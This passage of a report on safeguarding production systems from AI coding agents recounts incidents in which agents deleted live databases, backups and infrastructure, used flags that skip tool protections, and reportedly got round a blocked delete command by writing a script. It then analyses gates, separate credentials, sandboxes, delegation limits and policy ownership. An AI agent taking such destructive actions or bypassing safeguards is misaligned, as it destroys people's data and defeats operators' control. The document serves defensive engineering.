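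All 22 tables were reset, and the site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the project's record of past changes was out of date and didn't include them. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* entry records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

This case is less well documented than Grigorev's because it depends on one pseudonymous developer's post, but the mechanism is well supported. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) confirms how the shadow database works and quotes Prisma's own warning about it. Madden leads Prisma's engineering team and was promoting the upcoming Prisma 8, which compares versions offline and needs no shadow database.

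Madden argues that such losses are failures of the tools more than of the agents. When a database tool blocks a risky command in an automated run, its error message may name the option that skips the protection, and agents often use that option. In another case he mentions, a request about a single field led to 87 tables being deleted, because a settings file pointed to production and the tool never checked for that. Better tools would help, but he concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the production password from connecting directly.

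### Which control could have prevented each loss?

The agents' actions are reasonably well established, but the answers in this table are inferences from the accounts, because nobody has rerun the incidents with other controls in place.

| Control | Replit | Terraform | Supabase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-request review | No | Only if a pipeline held the sole key to production | No |
| Runtime gate | Yes, if it refused writes during the freeze | Yes, if it checked what the command would delete | Yes, if it checked which database the command used |
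| Separate credentials | Yes | Yes, if the agent's key covered only the new site | Yes |
| Sandbox | Yes, if it blocked the live database | Probably not | Yes, if it blocked the live database |
| Protected backup | No, but it could restore the data | No, but recovery would have been faster | No, but it could have restored everything |

Pull-request review protects least here, because the agents didn't need to merge anything to affect live systems. Grigorev mentions Atlantis, a program that applies Terraform changes to production only through a reviewed pipeline. It would have helped if the agent had had no AWS key of its own. He considered it excessive for a solo project, where he would be approving his own pull requests.

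A runtime gate has to check what a command will affect as well as its text. `terraform destroy` is the same command whether the state file lists a few duplicates or the whole course platform. Asking Grigorev to approve it would probably not have saved the database, since he already thought the command was a good idea. A gate could instead have used Terraform to list the resources about to be deleted, and blocked the command if the production database was among them. Grigorev would probably have noticed the database too if he had been shown that list.

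Similarly, in the Supabase case, a rule against commands containing "drop" or "reset" would have let `diff` through. Antipov recommends asking for confirmation before any command that starts with `prisma migrate`, which would have caught it. Grigorev doubts that blocking commands is enough. He recalls a social media post about a coding agent that was blocked from using the delete command `rm -rf` and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. The story is second-hand, but a gate that only checks commands does have this weakness.

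Separate credentials would have worked in all three cases, whatever commands the agent ran. They are simplest when the task is purely development, as in Replit's current setup. Grigorev's agent was supposed to create live resources, so a rule of "no access to production" would have prevented the task as well as the accident. The agent needed credentials that worked for the new site but not for the course platform, and a separate AWS account is a straightforward way to provide them. Protecting the course platform with a sandbox would have been difficult, because the agent had to reach AWS, where the platform also ran.

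The retailer could give its coding agent a test database with invented orders. The retailer should also check that the agent can't find the live database's password in a settings file on the developer's laptop.

Backups don't prevent a deletion, and they help afterward only if they survive it. In April 2026, the founder of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, reported another loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted under the name lifeof_jer. According to the post, a coding agent deleted the production database and all volume-level backups with a single request, in nine seconds. The agent had been working on a minor problem in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, according to Tom's Guide's *I guessed instead of verifying*. Protected backups therefore need separate credentials that the agent doesn't have.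 Even a backup that survives may be some hours old. If the retailer restored last night's copy of its orders, it would have to add today's refunds from the payment provider's records, or it might pay some of them twice.

### Deployment authority and sub-agents

Some coding agents are meant to affect production, for example by starting a deployment. The one in Tallam's architecture can read code, propose changes, run tests, open pull requests and call a tool named `trigger_deployment`. It is also connected to the company's store of passwords.

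The agent can read code and run tests without interruption. When it calls `trigger_deployment`, the gate holds the call and escalates it to a person. If the deployment goes badly, the gate can use the pipeline's rollback function. Rollback restores the old software but not necessarily the data, so it wouldn't by itself bring back a table the new version had deleted.

The agent may also hand part of its work to a sub-agent, such as one that writes tests. Tallam's gate looks at the whole chain of delegation instead of only the latest caller. Each link *i* has a set of permissions K<sub>i</sub>, and a link can pass on only permissions that it has itself. The sub-agent's effective authority is what all the sets have in common:

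K* = K<sub>0</sub> ∩ K<sub>1</sub> ∩ K<sub>2</sub>

For the retailer, the chain might look like this:

| Link | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Developer (K<sub>0</sub>) | read code, propose changes, run tests, open pull requests, deploy |
| Coding agent (K<sub>1</sub>) | the same, but each deployment needs a person's approval |
| Test-writing agent (K<sub>2</sub>) | read code, propose changes, run tests |

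Only reading code, proposing changes and running tests appear in all three sets. Suppose the test-writing agent reads a file with injected instructions and tries to deploy. The gate denies the call without sending anyone an approval request, so a developer can't approve it by mistake. If the main agent makes the same call, the developer gets an approval request.

This works only if the gate can distinguish the two agents. If the sub-agent runs with the main agent's credentials and nothing records the delegation, its request to deploy looks like it came from the main agent.

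Tallam also addresses a leak that could result from two permitted steps. An agent might need to read a password to configure a service, and also be allowed to open pull requests in public repositories. Together, these permissions would let it publish the password, so the gate rejects a plan that contains both steps.

Approval in this design depends on the permission an action needs rather than the tool's name, so a merge that automatically starts a deployment should need the same approval as `trigger_deployment`. This works only if someone labels each tool correctly, and a general command line is hard to label because it can do almost anything. Grigorev's agent deleted the course platform from a command line. Even if the gate had recognised the command and escalated it, the request would have gone to Grigorev, who was in favour of running it.

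The coding example, like the rest of the architecture, has not been tested on live agents, but delegation never added permissions in tests of the decision engine.

### When a coding agent edits the rules

Grigorev has now set protection against deletion in two places, a line in a Terraform file and a setting in AWS itself. A coding agent that can edit the file can remove the line, which is one reason to keep the AWS protection as well. Grigorev acknowledges that a command can turn off the AWS protection too.

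Runtime gates have the same dependency when a company keeps their rules in a repository, where a coding agent could raise the refund limit from 500 to 5,000 dollars. Tallam recommends storing policies as versioned text so that security and platform teams can review and test changes as they do with code. Tallam's chain of permissions doesn't prevent such an edit by itself, because the coding agent changes the rules for what another agent may do without ever calling the refund tool.

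#### Separate ownership

The retailer could keep its refund rules in a separate repository owned by the finance and security teams. The coding agent could read the rules and suggest changes, but its credentials wouldn't let it write to the repository.

The owners need to control more than the file with the 500-dollar limit. A change to any of these could weaken the gate while leaving that file untouched:

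- the settings that determine which tool calls the gate checks
- the labels that mark a tool or a record as sensitive
- the list of people who may approve a refund
- the automated job that checks policy changes
- the file that names the owners

A separate repository makes some ordinary work slower. Suppose a coding agent changes the refund tool to take amounts in cents instead of dollars. A rule that allows amounts up to 500 now allows only five dollars, and most refunds fail until the owners update it. The opposite change is worse, because if the rule allowed 50,000 cents and the tool switched to dollars, the gate would allow refunds of 50,000 dollars without any change to the policy. The owners should therefore also review changes to the arguments of any tool that their rules mention.

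#### Required review

Code ownership has little effect unless the platform blocks the merge until an owner approves, which branch protection can do. The approval shouldn't come from the developer who gave the agent the task, or from an agent using an owner's account.

The reviewer also needs to see the effect of the change. The retailer could run last month's refund requests through the old and new rules and list those whose outcome changes. A finance manager who can't read Cedar can still judge whether forty refunds between 500 and 900 dollars should have gone through. The list can't include kinds of requests that nobody made last month, so someone still has to read the rule.

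#### Automatic comparison

Cedar's comparison of policy versions covers those missing cases for ordinary rules, because it considers every possible request. How the retailer sets up the comparison affects what it catches:

- It should compare the proposed rules with the ones now in force. If it looks only at the last commit, an agent could raise the limit in one commit and tidy the file in the next, and the comparison would find no difference.
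- The comparison job should come from the protected main version. Otherwise the pull request that raises the limit could also disable the check.
- If the analysis can't handle a rule, such as one with temporal conditions, the change should go to an owner instead of passing automatically.

Prisma 8 has a similar check for databases. It labels each step of a planned change as additive, widening, data or destructive, and an automated check can use the labels to hold back destructive steps. Labels like these also help a company decide who has to approve a change. The retailer could require approval from the head of finance for any rule that allows more refunds, and from one of the policy's regular owners for a rule that allows fewer. Rules that allow fewer refunds still need review because a mistaken rule that blocks every refund also counts as "less permissive".
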